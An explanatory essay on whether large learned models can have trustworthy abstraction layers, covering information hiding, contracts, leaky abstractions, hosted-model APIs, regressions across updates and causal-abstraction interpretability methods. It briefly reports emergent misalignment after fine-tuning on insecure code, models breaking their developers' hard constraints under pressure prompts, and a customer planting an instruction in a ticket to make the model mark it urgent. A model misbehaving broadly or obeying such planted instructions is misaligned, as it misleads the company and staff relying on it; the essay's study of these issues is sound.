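# Abstraction layers over the internals of large learned models

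## What does it mean to hide a component's internals?

An abstraction layer is a simpler description of a component that people can rely on without looking at its internals. Software consists largely of such layers. A programmer who keeps records in a database writes queries and never reads the code that arranges the records on disk, and few people who use a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) read the instructions it produces. Companies now also use large learned models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, as components in their products. But these models' behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Software engineers and AI safety researchers do not yet know whether such a model can have an abstraction layer as trustworthy as a database's, or what that layer would have to describe.

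### Information hiding and contracts

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) explained the principle with a small program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the conventional design, each processing step is a module, and all the modules work directly on the same stored text, with its characters packed four to a machine word. A programmer who later wants to store the text differently has to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, only one module deals with storage. The others get characters by calling its functions, so changing the storage format requires changing only that module. Parnas called this criterion information hiding, meaning that each module conceals one design decision from the others.

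A user of the sorting module could ask for the tenth line in alphabetical order but could not tell when the sorting happened, because the design hid that decision. The module could therefore sort everything in advance or search for each line on demand. Parnas also considered it an error that his design revealed too much about the rotations. It fixed their order, which no user needed, and so ruled out a version that produced them alphabetically from the start.

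Hiding a decision works only if the caller has something else to rely on. In *Applying “Design by Contract”*, Meyer (1992) compared the relation between a routine and its caller to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer hands over a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. A contract pairs an assumption (what the caller must ensure) with a guarantee (what the component then delivers). If the assumption fails, the guarantee doesn't apply and the bug is in the caller. If the assumption holds but the guarantee fails, the bug is in the component. Meyer also ruled out hidden clauses, so a caller who meets the written conditions doesn't have to meet any others.

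In the contract for a routine that sorts numbers, the assumption is that the caller passes a finite list of numbers, and the guarantee is that the routine returns them in ascending order. Insertion sort, which slots each number into place among those already sorted, satisfies this contract. So does merge sort, which halves the list, sorts the halves and merges them. A programmer can swap one for the other and every caller still gets the same result.

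### Leaks

Callers may still notice the change. Insertion sort needs roughly 250 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers in random order, and merge sort needs about 20 million, so a program that used to answer at once may appear to hang after a swap from merge sort to insertion sort. The order of the results can also change. When sorting staff records by department, some algorithms keep records from the same department in their original order and others don't. If the contract doesn't specify how to order ties, a caller that depends on the old order will break after the swap. Each of these is a leak, meaning that a hidden detail changes what the user of an abstraction layer sees.

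Joel Spolsky (2002) generalized from such cases in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, which delivers data reliably over the internet by running on top of IP, a protocol that may lose, reorder or corrupt data. TCP checks what arrives and has missing data sent again, but it can't fix a severed cable, and it becomes very slow on an overloaded network. Database queries leak too, because two logically equivalent queries can differ in speed by a factor of thousands. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning, since anyone dealing with a leak must understand what the layer hides.

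The law is probably too strong as stated. A reply in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls it "overly dogmatic", noting that software for very large integers gives the same results whatever multiplication the processor provides. The reply grants that the law is essentially true but argues that it misses the point, because without abstractions all code would depend on all other code and nobody could maintain it. That is why engineers keep using layers they know leak. It also helps that the leaks in these examples are fairly narrow. An overloaded network slows TCP but does not make it present garbled text as correct. When a query is slow, a programmer can use a query-plan analyser to see which steps the database chose, then fix the query. With a learned model, it is harder to rely on failures being this limited or to trace and fix them this way.

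### A component that nobody specified

A contract is one form of specification. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, define a specification as a precise description of a component's expected behaviour, inputs and outputs. They credit specifications with much of engineers' ability to build on earlier work, because people can split a system into parts, then reuse, check and repair those parts. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, show what happens without a specification by comparing tax software with a system that captions photographs. A tax return is either right or wrong, and if it is wrong, an engineer can check the income and deductions modules in turn to find the one that failed on the input it received. There is no comparable test for a caption, and human judges disagree about which captions are good. Kästner and colleagues note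 that developers turn to machine learning precisely because they have no specification to program from.

One image-captioning system chains three learned models: a detector finds objects, a sentence writer produces candidate captions from the list of objects, and a ranker picks one. For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". No single model was clearly at fault. The detector had wrongly reported a blender, though with low confidence, the sentence writer had produced an implausible phrase, and the ranker had chosen it anyway. In another case, researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, and the caption got worse because the sentence writer added a person who was not in the picture. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) argues that such self-defeating improvements happen because learned models lack an explicit specification, so they become entangled with one another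 and rarely behave as modules.

The difference between learned models and ordinary software is one of degree. Most software specifications are informal documentation, and many cover only part of the software's behaviour. Kästner and colleagues argue that an engineer can still write a better specification when a dispute arises. It is much less clear what a better specification would contain for a chat assistant or a model that writes captions.

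### The parts of a language model

Engineers who cannot specify a component's behavior from the outside might hope to understand it by studying its internals. Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose layout is simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs.

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model is thousands of entries long. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The running vector at each token's position is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network), and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back into it. If x is the vector before a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

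x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads calculates a weight for every earlier position and brings over a weighted mix of the information there. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle of this computation are neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

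Training sets the entries of the matrices, called weights or parameters, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations, the vectors that the network computes at each layer, differ for every input.

So every number in the calculation can be inspected. But Parnas observed that his two designs could end up as identical machine code, because the division into modules exists in the versions of a program that people use to change and understand it. A learned model has no such version, only the one that runs. The residual stream also resembles the design Parnas rejected, since every block reads from and writes to one shared store, and any later block can come to depend on anything an earlier one has put there. Stoica and colleagues remark that even with all of a model's parameters, finding the cause of a wrong answer is far from trivial.

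### Features, circuits and the spread of changes

Researchers have mostly failed to assign a function to each head, neuron and layer, even though these look like natural parts. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons tend to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

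Many researchers therefore describe activations in terms of features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually look for it as a direction in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that no satisfying formal definition of a feature exists. The superposition hypothesis would explain why features don't match individual neurons. It holds that a network can represent more features than its activation vectors have entries by giving them slightly overlapping directions, provided that each feature is rarely active. A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph (the diagram of which block's output feeds into which) that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Unlike Parnas's modules, which designers choose in advance, features and circuits are hypotheses about a network that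 already exists.

Nobody designed boundaries between a learned model's parts, so a change made for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), drawing on experience at Google well before today's language models. Suppose a model combines input signals x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of x₁ changes, retraining may change the weight on every other signal, and adding or removing a signal can do the same. They called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extended it to training settings and the choice of data.

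In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to write insecure code also misbehaved on prompts unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes this effect, emergent misalignment, as robust across model families and sizes, and its cause as contested. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the residual stream that existed before fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. A narrow change to a model can therefore have broad effects without changing everything. The model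 has internal structure, but no engineer designed that structure or would have guessed it from the training task.

### Proved, estimated, observed

People use the sentence "the component does X" to make very different claims. The strongest is a proof that the output has the stated property for every input in a declared domain. A mathematician can prove, for example, that merge sort correctly sorts every finite list. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out a more routine example, the type systems in modern programming languages, which let a compiler prove before a program runs that a module meets certain specifications. The same paper holds that learned systems are not well suited to such proofs, and that verification can only cover properties people can specify. Proofs about neural networks do exist, but for narrow properties and domains, such as every image that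 differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel. Many of them use an over-approximation, a simpler model whose possible outputs include all those of the original.

An estimate of a component's failure rate applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If an engineer draws 1,000 inputs at random from that distribution and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on it is below about 0.3%. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that come from elsewhere, especially those chosen by someone searching for a failure.

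The weakest claim is the observation that the component behaved well on the inputs someone tried. A hand-picked test set, however large, supports only this claim because nobody can say what population it represents.

Dingler (2026) argues in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that contracts for language models are typically probabilistic and tied to examples, whereas a conventional contract covers every input. One example requires at least 95% of outputs on a reference distribution to parse in the required format, a claim that is estimated from a sample. Another sets a minimum factuality score on a "golden set" of reference cases. Unless those cases are a random sample, meeting the minimum is only an observation about them. Either standard may be enough for a drafting assistant whose output a person reads, but would be unacceptable for tax software.

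### Behaviour or internals

An abstraction layer can describe a model's behaviour or its internals. A layer over behaviour relates inputs to outputs, as the sorting contract does, without specifying how the model computes the outputs. A layer over internals gives a simpler account of that computation, for instance that certain directions represent the subject of a sentence and a certain attention head copies it forward. Its users hope to reason from that account and ignore the weights.

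Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Its behaviour can be described as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder. Internally, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone who only wants sums can ignore this method, but it matters to anyone who wants to alter the network or predict what it will do on untested inputs. The same review cites image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. "It identifies fish" would adequately describe such a model's behaviour on photographs of anglers, but a user would need to know what the model relied on to foresee that it might fail on photographs of fish in the sea.

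## Can a hosted language model be used as a fixed component?

Most engineers who build on a language model never see its weights. They send text to a company's servers through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and get text back. The company hides everything else, so the API is an abstraction layer over the model's behaviour. To rely on the API as they rely on a database, engineers need a way to specify what it should return, and it has to keep returning that after the company adjusts or replaces the model.

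Suppose a software company wants a model to summarise customers' support tickets so that its staff know which to answer first. One ticket reads: "You charged me twice for March. Please refund one payment before Friday, when my card expires." A good summary would mention the double charge, the refund request and the deadline, and mark the ticket as urgent.

### Prompts and signatures

The simplest way to tell a hosted model what to do is with a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as "Summarise this ticket in one sentence and rate its urgency." Developers train models to follow instructions, and the models usually do, but nothing enforces the prompt. The model may still write two sentences, or leave out the ticket's deadline, which the prompt didn't mention. Small changes in wording can also change the results, so a prompt that an engineer has tuned for months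 tends to mix what the engineer wants with phrases that happened to work on one model.

DSPy, a programming framework for language models, keeps these apart. The paper that introduced it, *DSPy* (2023), defines a signature as a set of input fields, a set of output fields and an optional instruction. For the tickets, the engineer could write "ticket -> summary, urgency". DSPy expands the field names into a prompt. An optimiser can then try different wordings and worked examples, and keep those that score best on a measure the engineer supplies. Dingler points out that this makes the wording a replaceable implementation detail, much as Parnas's design made the storage format one.

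DSPy's developers call this step compiling, but an ordinary compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, while DSPy's optimiser only searches for a prompt that does well on the examples it has. According to *DSPy Assertions* (2023), the types in a signature constrain the output only softly, so that paper adds checks written in code. If a check fails, the software can run the model again. An engineer could catch an invented refund by checking that any sum of money in the summary also appears in the ticket. Catching a missing deadline would require a separate check.

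### Output schemas

An output schema describes the format of the data that a program expects. The ticket schema might require JSON, a standard text format for labelled fields, with a summary of at most 200 characters and an urgency of "low", "medium" or "high". Software can check the output after the model has written it, or restrict what the model can write. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrict the output by turning the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next. When the model reaches the urgency field, the software rules out every token that doesn't begin or continue one of the three permitted words, and picks from the rest.

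The result fits the schema for every possible ticket, provided that the model finishes its output and the provider supports all the schema's rules (each provider supports only some). This is the interface's only guarantee that holds for every input, and it covers only the format. A wrong summary, such as "Customer wants to cancel their subscription" with urgency "low", fits the schema as well as the correct one. If the model would otherwise have written "unclear", the schema forces it to choose one of the three urgency levels, and nothing in the output shows the receiving program that the urgency was in doubt.

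*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the best of them got only 83.0% of the values right from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of information extracted from web pages, three of the researchers checked 100 outputs against the original pages. Every output fitted its schema, but about a third of the values needed correcting.

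Enforcing a schema can also make the answers worse. When *ExtractBench* repeated 210 extractions with the providers' enforcement switched on, accuracy and the share of valid outputs sometimes fell. The paper suggests that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult part of a complicated schema and still get the rest right. Some tools therefore let the model write freely and repair the output afterwards, but repairs can hide errors. Suppose the model wraps its JSON in the markers used to display code, and also writes a 300-character summary that is too long for the schema. If a program strips the markers and records the problem as fixed, the summary is still invalid. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models that received their schemas only in the prompt, found that engineers who record just one of two such errors can draw the wrong conclusion about what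 to fix.

### The laboratories' behaviour documents

A prompt and a schema are unlikely to cover every odd ticket, such as one that asks for medical advice or threatens a member of staff. Model developers publish documents on how their models should behave in general, and they also use such documents in training. The most detailed, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Claude's Constitution, are the closest thing to a manufacturer's specification. They contain principles on accuracy and on when to push back against an instruction, but they can't determine whether a one-sentence summary should mention an expiring card.

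Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested whether the Model Spec settles hard cases. They started from a list of 3,307 values, had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other, and collected answers from twelve models. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Another language model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

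Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges found that all five answers broke it for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% in a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that when five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In one example, answering a risky question broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. The Model Spec was too loose in other places. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build self-defence tools, every model declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some gave useful safety advice and others just refused. The judges rated all of these answers compliant.

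Any two of the judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. One dispute was over a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge passed it because it contained no false statements, and another failed it because they considered the omission inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues chose deliberately difficult requests, so their percentages don't describe everyday use. Still, Meyer's courier contract works because both sides can tell whether the package arrived within four hours. If readers of a document disagree on about a quarter of hard cases, the two sides can't use it to settle who is at fault in those cases.

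In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow these documents. They consider it a minimum standard that a model satisfy its developer's guidelines when the developer's own model is the judge. They audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of desired behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted individual rules from the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution and wrote four test prompts for each rule, from a plain request to one that pressures the model to break the rule. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's hard constraints on 36.2% of prompts. Two Claude models broke the hard constraints in Claude's Constitution on 0% and 3.4% of prompts. Much of this difference comes from the documents, since the same Claude models broke the Model Spec's hard constraints on about 19% of prompts.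 GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test. On a smaller set of the prompts, GPT-5.5, released after that version, broke hard constraints 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

These percentages are rough. When Rhodes and Singer replaced the judge with models from two other companies, the ranking of the tested models barely changed, but one model's overall compliance score varied by up to 22 points. Their method also tended to drop qualifications from rules, which makes violations look more common than they are. An engineer could use such results to choose between models, but the percentages are too unreliable to write into a contract.

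### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

The laboratories' documents leave the details of a product to whoever writes the prompt, and prompts omit some requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied what happens to the missing requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20. Scripts and language models checked every output against all 20. People also checked a sample and agreed with the language models 95.6% of the time.

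In 41.1% of cases, models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were especially good at guessing requirements about format. They did worse on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The deadline in the ticket is one of these, because most tickets don't have a deadline.

The researchers measured the effect of updates across three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Most results stayed the same or improved, but performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made its outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A better model may follow stated instructions more closely, but an unstated requirement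 depends on the model's default behavior, which its developer may change without knowing that anyone relies on it. The abstraction leaks here as it does when a program relies on the order in which a sorting routine returns tied records.

Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models miss more of them when the list is long. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met 98.7% of requirements on average when each prompt contained only one, but 85.0% and 79.7% respectively when it contained 19. DSPy's COPRO optimiser, which rewrites prompts automatically, improved results on two tasks and slightly worsened them on the third. When Yang and colleagues gave it a separate check for each requirement, it improved results on all three, by an average of 5.8%. An optimiser can therefore find better wording, but engineers still have to work out what they want. Newer models can probably handle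 longer lists, though experiments on them show that updates still cause losses in performance.

### Losses that averages hide

Companies usually present a new model with its average scores on benchmarks. Let pᵢ be the probability that the old model handles item i correctly, and qᵢ the same probability for the new model. Over n items, the average changes by

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)

Gains and losses offset each other in an average. If the new model improves from 60% to 100% on ten of 100 ticket types and falls from 100% to 60% on eight others, the average rises by 0.8 points. A team that looks only at the average sees a small improvement, even if the eight types include every refund request.

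Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured these hidden changes in three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they ran 900 benchmark items 50 times on each model in July and August 2026. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. As a check, they shuffled the labels showing which model gave which answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. It found no reliable changes in the shuffled data. In the real data, every update brought both gains and losses on every benchmark:

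| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
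| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The 3.9-point drop in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring tolerated small differences in format. Someone reading the answers in a chat window might never notice these differences after an update, but they would break a program that expects an exact format.

Running each test once would miss many of these changes. Across all the comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses. When they picked one run of each model at random, only 87 of those 202 went from right to wrong. Another 88 items went from right to wrong in these single runs but were not reliable losses. The rates in the table are probably higher than they would be on easy work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often right on some runs and wrong on others.

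The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well models grade the relevance of a passage to a search query, using human grades as the correct answers. It kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With a prompt that asked for a grade directly, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one test set. With a prompt that broke the task into a series of questions, the same move raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

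Yu and colleagues report that the newer model, under the direct prompt, lost 28.0% of its predecessor's correct judgements. This is consistent with their accuracy figures only if it means 28.0% of all judgements, in which case the newer model would have lost nearly half of the correct ones. On the same measure, the loss from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%.

### Predicting and testing for regressions

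If engineers could tell which answers an update was likely to make worse, they could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer helped more often. No single sign worked best for every task and update.

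Low confidence looked like a better sign of regression than it would be in practice. Sheng and Lu measured how often a signal ranked a question that had regressed above one that hadn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one multiple-choice benchmark, low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly, but between 0.59 and 0.63 on all questions. A deployed system has to work with all questions, since nobody knows in advance which ones the old model would get right.

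Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases discussed, because the old model also replaced some correct new answers with wrong ones. This approach requires keeping the old model running, and several of the signals need access to internals that commercial APIs don't expose. Even with that access, monitoring tools such as probes, which read a property off a model's activations, can stop working after an update.

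Testing before adopting an update is more practical. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the company using a model write its own contract for the model's outputs, group its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and block any update that fails in any group, even if its average score is good. For the tickets, the contract might require every output to fit the schema, at least 95% of billing summaries to mention the amount in dispute, and no summary to contain a card number. Yang and colleagues would also have the company test requirements it leaves out of the prompt because the model already meets them.

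Chishti and colleagues tried their method on several Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times and checking much of the output by hand. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, while output for tasks that required JSON varied more. One database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one of them the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by Anthropic, but with so few runs it could have been chance. They present the trial as exploratory and leave open how to judge whether tests cover enough, where to set the thresholds, and how many runs are needed.

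### When the interface is good enough

An engineer could reply that a model can still be used as a component despite these problems. Providers often let customers pin a version, so that they keep requesting the same dated release. The company can then fix its prompt, enforce a schema, have people grade summaries of a random sample of its own tickets, and repeat the test before it changes anything. Some evidence supports this view. More than three quarters of Xu and Wu's knowledge items stayed practically the same across each update. When Yu and colleagues repeated their grading task three times on the same Gemini versions, accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. If staff read the original ticket before they act, an occasional poor summary does little harm, and the company needs only an estimated error rate.

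But pinning a version only postpones the next update. Providers retire old models on a published schedule, and customers then have to move to a newer one or lose access. A stable version name also doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4 while the API stayed the same, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests. A customer who sees worse answers usually can't tell whether the cause is the model, the servers or chance.

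Careful testing is also expensive. Dingler notes that ordinary software tests are practically free to rerun, while every test of a hosted model costs money. Comparing two models on 200 tickets, with 50 runs per ticket on each model as in Xu and Wu's study, takes 20,000 calls, or 100,000 if the product makes five calls per run. A company that cuts the number of runs to save money will miss more of the losses it is looking for.

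Even a large test would miss some failures. The company can only test for requirements that someone has thought of, and its estimated error rate doesn't cover customers who try to fool the model. A customer who learns that a model sorts the tickets might add a line telling the model to mark their ticket as urgent, and try other wordings until one works. To limit how often this works, the company would need a bound on the model's output distribution that also covers these tickets, or some understanding of how the model computes its answers, which the API hides.

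## How is a simple description of a network tested?

Someone who has a model's weights can propose a simple account of how the model computes its answers and test it on the model's activations, which an API customer can't do. Comparing outputs isn't enough. For example, a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might add a and b first or b and c first, and the total is the same either way. To tell the two methods apart, a researcher has to change an intermediate value and check whether the output changes as it would under one of the methods.

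Causal abstraction is the main formal theory of such tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and argue that most methods for studying a network's internals are special cases of it. Scientists have applied the same ideas to weather and brains, but neural networks are much better subjects because researchers can read and set every variable exactly.

### The algorithm, the network and the map

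In this theory, the simple description and the network are both causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. The simple description is the high-level model, and in the example its variables are a, b, c, the partial sum S = a + b, and the output S + c. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are the individual numbers in its activations. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and recomputes everything that depends on it. If c is 3 and a researcher sets S to 10, the high-level model outputs 13, whatever a and b are.

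An alignment map connects the two models by assigning each variable of the algorithm a group of activations in the network and a function that translates those activations into values of that variable. For S, the group might be four neurons in the second layer, and the function might translate one pattern of their activity as 9. The groups can't overlap, but they don't have to include every activation.

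Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. The map translates i into an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm, and translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, written τ. The algorithm is an exact description of the network if

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that the map covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

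Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment map amounts to ignoring some variables, grouping others, and merging some of their values. One of their examples is a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. The map ignores one of its three hidden neurons, groups the other two, and keeps only whether the first number, x₁, is at least as large as the second, x₂. The result is a simple rule that outputs x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise.

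### Swapping states between two runs

When researchers intervene on a network, they usually insert activations taken from a run on another input, because invented activations may be unlike anything the network ever produces. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces the state at one site with the state that site had when the network ran on a source input.

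Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the source gives S = 4 + 5 = 9, and putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6), record the activations at the site that should hold S, run it on (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the site with the recording. The output depends on what the site carries:

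| What the site carries | Network's output after the swap | Agrees with the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | Yes |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | No |
| a + b + c | 15 | No |
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | No |

A single pair can agree by luck. With the source (4, 2, 6), the algorithm predicts 6 + 3 = 9, and a site that carries only a also gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, because b is the same in both inputs. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

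IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree) / (pairs tested)

The score depends on how researchers choose the pairs. If they draw each number at random from 0 to 9, a site that carries *a* but not *b* scores about 10%, since *b* matches in one pair out of ten. If they draw only 0s and 1s, the same site scores about 50%.

Researchers can run every possible test when the domain is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, in which each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results, and four neurons in the first hidden layer represent each check. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each check. Their code confirmed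 that the algorithm described the network exactly, which amounts to a proof for this domain. No one can run every test on a language model, so researchers can only estimate its IIA from a sample. Proving a description over continuous inputs requires other methods.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues knew which neurons to swap because they had written the weights themselves. When researchers trained the same network on examples instead, they could not tell from the weights where it stored the result of either check, or whether it made those checks at all. A trained network may also spread a variable over many polysemantic neurons.

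A two-neuron network from the same paper illustrates the problem. It computes x₁ AND x₂ for inputs of 0 or 1. It stores the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. It then undoes the rotation, adds the two values and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should give 1 AND 1, which is 1. But if a researcher replaces the first neuron's value instead, the sum is about 2.2, so the network outputs 0 and the test fails. If the researcher rotates both states back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the sum is exactly 2 and the test passes.

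Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe how it works:

1. The researcher picks a variable of the algorithm, such as S, a site in the network (a layer and a token position), and the number of dimensions, k, that should hold the variable.
2. A matrix R rotates the activations at that site into new coordinates.
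3. For each base–source pair, the software rotates both states, copies k of the coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation.
4. The software compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer for the same swap, and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.
5. After training, the researcher measures the IIA on pairs that the software didn't train on.

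If h₁ is the activation on the base and h₂ the activation on the source, the third step replaces h₁ with

h′ = h₁ + RᵀPR(h₂ − h₁)

where P keeps the chosen k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. For true-or-false variables, Li and colleagues set k to 1 and repeated the training for each candidate layer and position. A variant called boundless DAS learns k as well. On the shapes puzzle, DAS found a rotation under which the algorithm describes the trained network.

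A rotation is a fairly strict kind of map, and Geiger and colleagues worry that it may be too strict, since a network could store a variable in a form that no rotation can separate. Their theory also allows non-linear maps. But looser maps make the test easier to pass, and researchers have proved that the test becomes uninformative if any map is allowed.

### Patching, circuits and scrubbing

Many researchers call the same swap activation patching. Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms, although some researchers also use "patching" for other changes, such as setting an activation to zero. Researchers often use patching to test whether a particular component supports a particular behaviour, without having a complete algorithm to compare the network with.

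A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, should complete with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on a corrupted version of the sentence that no longer points to Mary, but restores one component's activations from the original run. Let g be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Then

recovery = (g after patching − g corrupted) / (g original − g corrupted)

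If g is 4 on the original sentence, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, then patching the component recovers 75% of the behaviour. In causal abstraction, this test corresponds to an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the component's state and the output. Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one component passes to another.

Circuit analysis applies the same approach to a set of components, called a circuit. To test whether a circuit produces a behaviour on its own, a researcher overwrites the activations of all other components, for example with zeros or with activations from other inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In this test, the circuit is the high-level model, and the alignment map ignores the other components.

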